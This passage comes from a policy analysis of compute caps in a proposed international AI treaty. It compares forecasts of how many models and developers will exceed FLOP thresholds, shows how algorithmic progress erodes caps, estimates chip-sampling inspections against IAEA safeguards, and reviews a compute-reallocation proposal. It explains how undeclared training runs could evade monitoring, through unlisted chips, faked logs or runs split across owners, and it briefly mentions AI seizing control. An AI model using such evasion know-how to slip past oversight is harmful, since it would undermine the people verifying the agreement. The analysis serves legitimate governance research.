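| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

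In the median scenario, there are 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The count above 10^27 FLOP starts about a year later and passes 100 by 2030. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2028. Setting the cap ten times higher would therefore delay this growth by only about a year.

The aggressive scenario is best treated as an upper bound. Epoch added up the electricity that all the training runs would need and found its early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios unrealistic. It therefore halved the cost of the largest cluster in the aggressive scenario, which had been $2 trillion, and lowered the median figure by about a third, to $200 billion. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts in 2030, as much as the highest outside forecast for all AI data centres. The median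 scenario needs about 50 gigawatts, half the power Epoch expected AI to have by then.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for training, rather than starting from the largest run, and divide it among size classes. To get the number of models in each class, they divide its share of the compute by the compute needed to train a typical model in that class.

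Suppose that developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year, and that 30% of it goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If a typical model in that range takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that is enough for ten models. If another 5% goes to models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a typical one takes 3 × 10^25, that is enough for about 17 more.

Kumar and Manning forecast, with 90% ranges, that 103 to 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 will be above 10^26. Epoch's median for models above 10^26 at that date would be around 150, at the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

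The gap is expected because the two methods treat added investment differently. In Epoch's method, more investment makes notable models larger but doesn't change how many there are, because their number is a separate input. If investment doubles, models that would have been just under 10^26 move above it. In Kumar and Manning's method, extra compute produces additional models unless developers put it all into bigger ones.

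Epoch tested its forecast by changing one input at a time. In the first years, the number of models above 10^26 depends heavily on how many developers keep up with the leader. By 2030 that hardly matters, because the leading runs will be far above 10^26. The total number of models and their spread across sizes then matter more. Using the spread from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two. Chip efficiency and the length of runs make little difference.

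Kumar and Manning's result depends most directly on total compute and how it is divided among models. They assumed that AI compute would grow 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 17-fold in two years. The world's stock of AI chips will probably have grown only about eightfold over 2025 and 2026. That leaves roughly half as much compute to divide as they assumed, which makes the lower half of their range more likely.

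### Where both forecasts are weakest

Both groups had to estimate the spread of model sizes from publicly known models, which are a poor sample of small ones. In Kumar and Manning's method, an error too small to notice in the total compute can double the number of small models, because each uses so little. In the example above, 1% of the year's compute would be enough to train 33 models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as many as the class above.

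Epoch warns of an undercount of fourfold or more, which in 2025 applied to the 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP levels. By 2030 it would also apply to 10^26 FLOP, because Epoch's median inputs imply that the largest run that year would use a little over 10^29 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much. The 235 notable models could then represent over 900 training runs, many of them by companies not considered notable enough to add to a database.

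Epoch also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across the four highest compute levels. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These results are encouraging for levels near the frontier, but Epoch checked its predictions against the same kind of public data it used to make them, so the test couldn't reveal models missing from both. Epoch also skipped the investment step in this test and extended the trend in training compute instead.

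### The forecasts against the record in late 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, Epoch's median forecast of the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has so far been too high. It put the number at ten by the start of 2026, when there were four candidates: Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. If guesses about 2026 models are right, Anthropic's Fable 5 (which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bring the number of candidates to six. For the start of 2027, the median forecast is about 30, and the conservative scenario has about 10.

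Some of the shortfall arises because developers rarely publish their training compute and nobody has estimated it for every new release. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train suggests that much of the shortfall is real. Kumar and Manning's forecast may turn out to be closer. If the number grew at a constant rate from the two models they counted in April 2025 to their range for 2028, it would now be between 8 and 14.

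The hardware, however, is about where Epoch AI expected it to be. Extending its inputs to the start of 2027 gives a largest run of 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Yet the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have built the clusters but are using them for things other than larger training runs. For a treaty, the forecasts are therefore a better guide to who could exceed a cap than to who is about to.

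The evidence is thinner at 10^25. Constant growth from the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 census to Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2028 would give 54 to 86 models today, but no public census is recent enough to confirm that estimate. It now seems likely that 15 to 25 developers have trained models above 10^25. If each had as many as the average developer in the census, they would have 41 to 69 models in total, which is at least compatible with the forecast.

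### From models to developers

A cap binds developers, but neither group forecast how many developers there would be. Epoch lists this as a subject for future work. The simplest way to convert a number of models into a number of developers is to use the average from the 2025 census, in which 12 developers had 33 models, or 2.75 each. But that average rises with time. If the same 12 developers each trained two large models a year, the total would grow by 24 models a year with no new developers. OpenAI had eight models in the census, and other companies could reach that number by 2028.

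The table applies both ratios to Kumar and Manning's forecast.

| Level | Models by the end of 2028 | Developers, at 2.75 models each | Developers, at 8 models each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 103–306 | 37–111 | 13–38 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 | 16–54 | 6–19 |

The extremes are unlikely. Thirteen developers above 10^25 is probably fewer than there are today, and 111 would require new companies to enter much faster than in the past 18 months. A sensible range for the end of 2028 is perhaps 25 to 60 developers above 10^25 and 10 to 30 above 10^26. The number of developers therefore grows too, but much more slowly than the number of models.

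Cumulative totals also include companies that have stopped training models above the level, as Inflection may have. A better measure would be the number of developers that train at least one such model in a given year. Calculating it requires knowing which releases involved a new training run. Epoch's forecast leaves out models made by further training an earlier one, so DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeek-V3 model it was built on count as one. Dividing the number of product releases by Epoch's ratio therefore overstates the number of developers.

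Diplomats need to know how many developers, and so how many governments, would oppose the cap. If smaller runs need approval, inspectors need to know how many runs there will be.

### Runs that would not happen

If a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP began at the start of 2027 and everyone obeyed it, the total number of such runs would stop growing that day. Based on Epoch's median forecast, the ban would prevent about 205 runs by 2030, though nobody could check that number afterwards.

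The number would also become less meaningful each year, because the cap would change the investment it depends on. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run at exactly 10^26 FLOP cost around $1 billion. A company barred from training anything larger would not need a $200 billion cluster for training. It might still build one to serve customers or run experiments, but those uses would have to justify the whole cost. Epoch says it did not account for the effect of regulation on the number of models.

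A cap would probably let smaller companies catch up with the leaders in training scale, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by spending more on each run. A company with $1 billion to spend on chips could train at the same scale as Google. More developers might then gather just below the cap than Epoch's historical distribution suggests, and some would want to go higher. After several years, any estimate of how many developers the cap binds would depend on guesses about what companies would have done without the treaty. The forecasts are most useful for the first year or two, when developers' existing plans and clusters show what they intended.

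### When better algorithms lower the level

As their spending grows, developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. A cap meant to hold capability steady therefore has to fall over time.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the estimate that MIRI cites, a developer could match the capability that a 10^25 FLOP cap originally allowed with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. At the three-year level, a 27th of the original, a 100-day run would need 107 H100s instead of 2,900, and renting them would cost about $500,000 instead of $14 million.

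Lowering the cap like this would bind many developers that had been free to train. At the end of 2026, the number of developers seems to rise about 3.5-fold for each tenfold fall in compute. At that rate, lowering the cap from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 would raise the number bound from 20 to about 120, even if no new company entered the field.

The industry would also grow. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, the number of developers above 10^25 rose from 12 to between 15 and 25, an increase of 16% to 63% a year. If that growth continued for three more years, a fixed cap at 10^25 would bind roughly 30 to 90 developers. A cap that fell by a factor of three each year would bind about 190 to 520.

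These figures depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. Epoch's 2025 forecast cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with training compute.

To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, Ho and colleagues looked at families of Meta's Llama models, which differ in size but share a training method. Within a family, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points to the score. Each year's best models gained another 0.30 points that their compute did not explain. Without better algorithms, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute to gain those points.

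The comparison within model families is the weak step because it covers only three families, with four models each. The Llama and Llama 2 families give annual improvements of fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1- to 50-fold. The Center for a New American Security earlier projected that the cost of training to a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. If hardware speed per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, algorithms account for about threefold, so the figure in the example is reasonable but not especially cautious.

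The next table shows where a cap that starts at 10^25 would have to be after three years. The last column uses the number of developers at each level today.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Cap after three years, FLOP | H100s for a 100-day run | Developers above that level now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 500 | 50 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 107 | 120 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^22 | 19 | 300 |
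| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 13 | 370 |

At sixfold a year, the prohibited run would fit on fewer than 16 H100s, the number that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Within three years, a treaty that at first bound about 20 companies would become almost impossible to verify.

### Whether the rate would hold under a cap

Progress may be getting faster. AP (2026) reported in November that METR, an independent group, had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful from the published version. If algorithmic progress did double in speed, a threefold annual improvement would become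 ninefold, and a cap at 10^25 would have to fall to 1.4 × 10^22 in three years.

Epoch AI found a similar change earlier. The best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This is weaker evidence of how quickly a cap would have to fall, because developers were also using more compute, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

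Progress may also be slower under a low cap, because many improvements work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which splitting a model into specialised parts saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many real improvements behave like this, the sixfold estimate, which comes mostly from frontier models, overstates how fast a cap at 10^23 or 10^24 would lose its effect. Ho and colleagues raise the same possibility but say they lack the data to test it.

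Algorithmic progress could also slow because research needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as a source of better algorithms, so slower growth in that investment slows their improvement. The model rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without more compute, which is the case in which a cap would lose its effect fastest.

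But a cap on the size of each run doesn't limit a developer's total research compute, and small experiments can produce important improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a faster way for models to relate the words in a text to one another, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could do that in 18 days. Even a ban on runs above 10^22 FLOP would have allowed it, which is why MIRI wants to restrict the research as well as the training.

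### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A regulator who wants to keep the number of models manageable can raise the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while a fixed threshold would capture more new models each year. Epoch AI expects fewer models within a factor of ten of the largest run, about 7 in 2025 and 11 in 2030, but its count also grows slowly. In its database, Epoch AI defines a "frontier" model by rank, as one of the top five by training compute at release.

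This suits a reporting rule, which is meant to direct a limited staff towards the models they know least about. A model that was exceptional two years ago no longer needs the same attention. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, and updating them as the technology and the market change. A regulator that raises the threshold too far loses some information but can lower the threshold again.

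A ban tied to the largest run would loosen only if someone broke it. If everyone obeyed, nobody could set a new record, and the limit would act as a fixed cap. Before February 2025, the largest model in Epoch's census was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the limit for everyone at a tenth of that, 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3 would then have raised the limit to 4.6 × 10^25. By breaking the ban once, xAI would have made it legal for all its competitors to train models about nine times as large as before.

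Developers would not reliably know the limit either. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, the limit is one tenth of its compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the outside guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 is right, the limit is 1.3 × 10^26. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a competitor's secret compute figure to know whether the run was legal. If the rule only required reporting, the company could file a report to be safe.

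The two kinds of threshold also move in opposite directions. If both start at 10^25 FLOP, a reporting threshold that follows a frontier growing 4.6-fold a year reaches nearly 10^27 after three years. A cap meant to hold capability steady falls to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period, about 2,600 times lower.

A limit can also rise for reasons other than the size of the largest run. Under Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes, laboratories would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they had met an agreed milestone for understanding and monitoring their models. Loss improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute, so a limit on loss would not need lowering each year to keep up with more efficient pretraining.

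## Why a lower cap multiplies monitoring and enforcement

A cap that falls each year to keep up with better algorithms gets harder to enforce each year, even if nobody buys another chip. The smallest run that breaks a cap of 10^25 FLOP needs a hundredth of the chips that would break a cap of 10^27, so inspectors have to do about a hundred times as much searching to find it. The other monitoring and enforcement work grows too, though more slowly in places, and some features of the chip industry make it easier than one would expect from the raw numbers.

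### How many chips to check

Suppose a forbidden run uses n of the world's N AI chips, and inspectors pick chips at random and check what each is doing. Each check hits the run with probability n/N and misses it with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that k checks all miss is (1 − n/N)^k, so

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A 95% chance of success requires a 0.05 probability of missing. If the run uses only a small share of the world's chips, this takes about 3N/n checks, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, or 20, is about 3.

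Epoch AI's January 2026 count was 15 million H100e. A 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP would use about one in 52 of those chips, so inspectors would need 155 checks during the run. The world will probably have a little over 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, which would raise every figure more than threefold.

| Cap | H100e in a 100-day run | Checks per 100 days, 15 million H100e | Checks per 100 days, 50 million H100e | Share of all chips checked each year |
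| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 155 | 520 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,550 | 5,200 | 0.04% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 15,500 | 52,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 155,000 | 520,000 | 4% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 1.55 million | 5.2 million | 38% |

At a cap of 10^23, inspectors would check nearly four chips in ten every year, which is hardly sampling. At 10^22, they would have to check every chip in the world nearly four times a year.

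Training more slowly on fewer chips barely helps hide a run that exceeds the cap. With half the chips, each check is half as likely to find the run, but inspectors have twice as long to look. Training with 8-bit numbers does help, because it halves the number of chips the run needs, so inspectors need twice as many checks to find it.

At these rates, inspectors would catch half of all 100-day runs within the first 23 days. By then the developer has used less than a quarter of the compute the cap allows, so it hasn't yet broken the cap and may say it never meant to. A monitoring threshold at one hundredth of the cap largely solves this, because the run passes the threshold after one day and the developer is then in breach for not having declared it.

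Under a fixed cap, the number of checks grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips. If in 2027 the stock grows 2.5-fold and the cap is cut to a third to hold capability steady, the number of checks grows 7.5-fold.

### What a check involves

The calculation assumes that inspecting a chip shows how its owner has used it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this could work. At random moments, on average once every ten days, software built into the chip would record a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer and inspector would then repeat short stretches of the training on a computer both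 trust, to confirm that the transcript produces the recorded fingerprints.

Shavit also calculates that inspectors would need to check 77,200 chips a year for a stock of 10 million H100s and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP. The formula above gives 37,800 for the same stock. Most of the difference comes from Shavit's assumption that chips run at their full rated speed, so a forbidden run needs fewer of them. For a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), Shavit's figure is 2.43 million checks a year, or about a quarter of all the chips.

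Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming each can check 1,000 chips a year. The estimate allows for a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100e in total. The world already has more than that. For 50 million H100e, Shavit's method gives about 390 inspectors and the formula above gives 190. At 10^23 FLOP, these figures rise to 39,000 and 19,000.

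### When the assumptions fail

No number of random checks can catch a run on chips that are missing from the list. With 50 million H100e in the world, the smallest forbidden run uses one chip in 170 under a cap of 10^27, one in 17,000 at 10^25 and one in 1.7 million at 10^23. To rule out a run on unlisted chips, the list would have to omit a smaller share of chips than that. Scattered omissions matter little at 10^27, because somebody would have to collect 290,000 unlisted chips, but at 10^23 four unlisted servers are enough.

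Shavit accepts that untracked older chips limit how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect. In 2023 there were hundreds of thousands of such chips, many without the necessary security features. There are now tens of millions of H100e, none of which were sold with a treaty in mind.

If a check reveals forbidden use only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks. That would be manageable with a cap at 10^25 FLOP. But if an owner can reliably fake the records, extra checks don't help at all. Shavit leaves detecting faked records as an open problem, though inspectors would have an advantage because a cheating owner must commit to the faked records without knowing which tests will be run.

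Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell that work apart from training. The plan therefore exempts some chips from logging until someone finds a way. Exempting a few hundred chips at each research centre might be harmless under a cap of 10^25, but under a cap of 10^23 each centre could use its exempt chips to break the cap several times a year.

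Checking one company at a time is also risky, because several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to a joint training run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single pool, as the table does. This requires every government to admit the same inspectors, or at least trust their results.

### Why small runs disappear into the noise

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A determined cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the system is only about as reliable as the weakest of these four checks.

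The first two tasks stay much the same when the cap falls, although there are more declarations to examine. Ruling out undeclared work gets much harder. Suppose power meters at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has 1.475 million H100e, are accurate to 1%. An undeclared 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP would take a fifth of the site and would be easy to detect from its power use. But the 1% error is equivalent to 14,750 H100e, enough for five 100-day runs at 10^25 FLOP or 500 at 10^23. Detecting a single run at 10^23, which needs about 29 H100e, would require meters accurate to 0.002%.

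Baker and colleagues see the same difficulty and limit their proposals to training that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP and above. Within that range, they think states could eventually build six largely independent ways to verify compliance, using security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people. Below it, they expect inspections to be more intrusive, reaching small clusters and even home computers, and to require more precise methods.

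Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, need the least new technology, but they also become less effective as runs get smaller, because a violation needs fewer accomplices. A laboratory could hardly train a model at 10^27 FLOP without a large staff knowing about it, whereas a run at 10^23 FLOP might involve only two researchers and a system administrator.

### Comparison with nuclear inspections

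The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It applies these checks, known as safeguards, in 192 states, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*. The IAEA reports that its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 sites in 2024, including places with only small amounts of nuclear material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, supported by nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

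IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards*, which is a few years old, describes a core of about 275 inspectors the agency regularly sends into the field. If that number is still about right, each inspector averages around 11 verifications a year. NEI Magazine reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days at sites in 2023, which is four to five days per verification.

These figures provide a second way to estimate the staff an AI treaty would need. At a site just large enough for a forbidden run, random sampling would average three checks during the run, so inspectors would visit nearly every such site every 100 days, which is the rate used in the table. For 10^24 and 10^23, the table extends the site estimates made for the MIRI draft agreement.

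| Cap | Sites large enough for a 100-day run | Visits a year | Inspectors, at the IAEA's pace | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips a year each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 10 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 300 | 1,100 | 100 | 19 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 500–2,000 | 1,800–7,300 | 170–670 | 190 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,000–9,000 | 7,300–33,000 | 670–3,000 | 1,900 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 12,000–90,000 | 44,000–330,000 | 4,000–30,000 | 19,000 |

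The two methods agree fairly well for caps of 10^25 and below. At 10^25, monitoring requires about as many sites and inspectors as nuclear safeguards do. At 10^23, it requires between 15 and 110 times as many inspectors as the IAEA regularly sends out. These figures are probably too low for the lowest caps, because work split among many small sites is harder to detect than the same work at one large site.

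Even an inspectorate of the right size might not provide enough assurance. In 2024 the IAEA concluded for only 75 of 190 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. The IAEA has worked for decades on ruling out undeclared material, which closely resembles the hardest task in AI verification, ruling out hidden chips.

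Under voluntary agreements, the IAEA checks only selected facilities in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. Most of the world's AI chips are in those two countries, so a compute treaty would need its most thorough inspections where nuclear inspections are among the lightest. The IAEA would struggle to take on the work itself. Madden reports that Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, describes current conditions as more financially strained than ever.

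### Lawful users and false alarms

Nearly all the chips that inspectors check would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. A business with one server of eight H100s could expect a check about once every 33 years under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but about three times a year under a cap of 10^23 FLOP.

Small developers would also have to keep records. The fingerprint on a chip covers only a fragment of a model, so an inspector can't tell from it whether the run was large or small. Shavit therefore requires a transcript for every run that a sampled chip took part in, including small ones. Saved versions of a large model can fill terabytes, and a small laboratory would need to store its own versions until inspectors had finished with them. Shavit notes that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% on training far more readily than one of 20%. The higher figure seems more likely for a university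 group with no staff to handle the paperwork.

Some lawful users would fail a check because of a faulty log, a missing file or a chip moved without notice. If this happens in one check in a thousand, inspectors monitoring 50 million H100e would face about 0.5 false alarms every 100 days at 10^27, 52 at 10^25 and 5,200 at 10^23. A real violation would produce about three genuine alarms at any of these levels, because inspectors make enough checks to hit the run three times on average. An alarm during a real violation would therefore probably be genuine at 10^27, but at 10^23 more than 99.9% of alarms would be false.

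Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the cluster and partial penalties. Inspectors could follow these steps for 52 cases in 100 days, but with 52 new cases every day they would have to close most of them after a quick look, which would make cheating easier to hide.

### States to persuade and actors to punish

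Only two countries have known sites large enough for a 100-day training run at 10^27 FLOP. A treaty with a cap at 10^25 also needs the consent of China, several Gulf and Asian states and much of Europe, and one with a cap at 10^23 needs the consent of nearly every country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes substantial political will for cooperation, which is a fair starting point for studying verification methods but a much larger assumption when almost 200 governments are involved.

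The major powers have some influence over reluctant states. Baker and colleagues mention using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. These measures might keep a 2,900-chip site out of a hostile state, though chip smuggling into China suggests they would sometimes fail, and nobody could expect them to keep out a few servers.

The punishments Baker and colleagues list for violations are sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and even cyberattacks or military strikes. These are measures against states and very large companies. A developer at 10^27 depends on buying hundreds of thousands of new chips, so losing its supply is a serious threat. But a group with four servers already owns everything it needs, and only the local police and courts can do much about it.

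A lower cap also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or government that fails to report a large violation on its own territory could count as complicit. But a government that can't plausibly claim to have overlooked a run on 290,000 chips can honestly overlook one on 29.

The number of potential offenders matters even if every run faces a 95% chance of detection. Suppose one capable actor in a hundred tries to break the cap each year. At a cap of 10^27, with 10 to 15 capable actors, there would be an attempt every seven to ten years, and inspectors would go well over a century between misses. At 10^23, with perhaps 20,000 capable owners, there would be 200 attempts a year, and inspectors would miss ten of them. To bring this down to one miss every two years, they would need to double the number of checks.

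### Tracking chips and asking cloud companies to check

The strongest reason to think these burdens may be manageable is that so few factories make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could produce the necessary chips. Monitors could record each chip there, follow it through packaging and shipping, and enter its buyer in a shared directory. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The amount of tracking work depends on the number of chips produced and hardly on the cap, so in principle tracking is as useful for a cap of 10^23 as for one of 10^25.

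If chip sales in 2027 are 2.5 times those of 2026, they will add about 80 million H100e, and chips in the directory would outnumber older ones within a year. Investigators would still have to find the 50 million H100e already sold. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, they would be looking for owners with at least 2,900 H100e, most of whom are businesses with customers, large electricity bills and purchase records. Under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, they would also have to find owners with as few as 29. The directory would need updating whenever somebody resold a server, and small owners have the least practice at reporting resales.

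Cloud companies could take over much of the work of clearing lawful users. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a model in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. The board compares this to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities.

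For every million chips a cloud company rents out, at most three customers at a time can have enough for a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP. At 10^25 the maximum is about 340. A customer at that level pays around $14 million, and the company probably has a sales manager who knows what the chips are for. At 10^23 the maximum is over 34,000, and each $140,000 order looks like ordinary business. The company could automate its checks, as banks do, but like the inspectors it would face a large number of false alarms. Some of the largest cloud companies also train their own models, so someone else would have to check those runs at every level.

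### Fewer sites and lighter duties

Moving chips into fewer buildings, as the MIRI draft would require, would save inspectors a lot of travel but wouldn't reduce the number of chips they have to check, which depends only on the total number of chips and the size of the forbidden run. Twenty-nine chips among a million in one hall are as hard to find by random checks as 29 chips in a separate building, provided that building is on the inspectors' list.

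Consolidation could still help by making each check faster. If inspectors based permanently at large sites could each check 5,000 chips a year, the staff needed would fall from 190 to about 40 for a cap of 10^25 and from 1,900 to 380 for a cap of 10^24. A cap of 10^23 would still require 3,800, about 14 times the IAEA's core of inspectors.

A treaty could also exempt small sites from inspection, for example any site that would need at least 1,000 days to exceed the cap. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, sites with up to 290 H100e would be exempt, including most university clusters and tens of thousands of small sites. The limit would fall to 29 H100e at 10^24 FLOP and to three at 10^23 FLOP. Three H100e is less than half of a standard server, so almost no site would qualify at the lowest cap.

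An exemption for states with few AI chips might be hard to withdraw once those states had bought more, judging by nuclear safeguards. Since 1974, states with little or no nuclear material have been able to sign a simplified safeguards agreement. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one, but 15 states still had the original version in 2024, and the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them.

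Automatic reporting by the chips themselves could make low caps easier to enforce. The UN board points out that such mechanisms wouldn't depend on how many auditors are available. If each chip kept a tamper-proof log of its work, millions of checks could be done at low cost. But the board found no agreement on whether this is feasible between rival states. Some experts estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. Even if it worked, older chips would remain outside the system, so a cap of 10^23 would be unenforceable for as long as many of them still work.

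At a cap of 10^25, the offsets together leave a job that an agency like the IAEA could do. A directory and searches for large holdings cover most chips, cloud companies know their big customers, and exemptions remove the small sites. Near 10^23, cloud checks, exemptions and consolidation all fail or fall far short, and tracking chips from the factory helps only with new ones. A cap of 10^24 is feasible only if states first find and consolidate their chips, and that search is the part of the MIRI draft most likely to fail.

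### Rules for only a few companies

Another way to keep the burden small is to regulate the leading companies directly, without limiting individual runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable. The companies would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. The companies would then limit the share of their computing power that goes to capabilities research and use the rest for other purposes, such as serving customers and safety research.

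In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capabilities research and 51% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year's delay is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

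The number of audits depends on how many companies take part, not on a FLOP level. Auditing five companies is a far smaller job than monitoring every site with 2,900 chips. Auditors would still have to confirm that each company had declared all its chips and settle disputes over research that improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to separate safety research from capabilities research.

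But the proposal limits training much less than a cap would. If OpenAI has 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, a 15% share is about 1 million, enough for three runs at 10^27 FLOP at the same time. This makes small errors tolerable, since a company that hid 1% of its chips, or 70,000 H100e, would gain only a little speed. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, those 70,000 H100e would be enough for two forbidden runs.

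The proposal also depends on the covered companies staying ahead. If the rule applied only to the five leading US developers, the owners and users of the remaining two-thirds or so of the world's AI chips could train whatever their hardware allowed. Every month that the five slowed down would give the others time to catch up.
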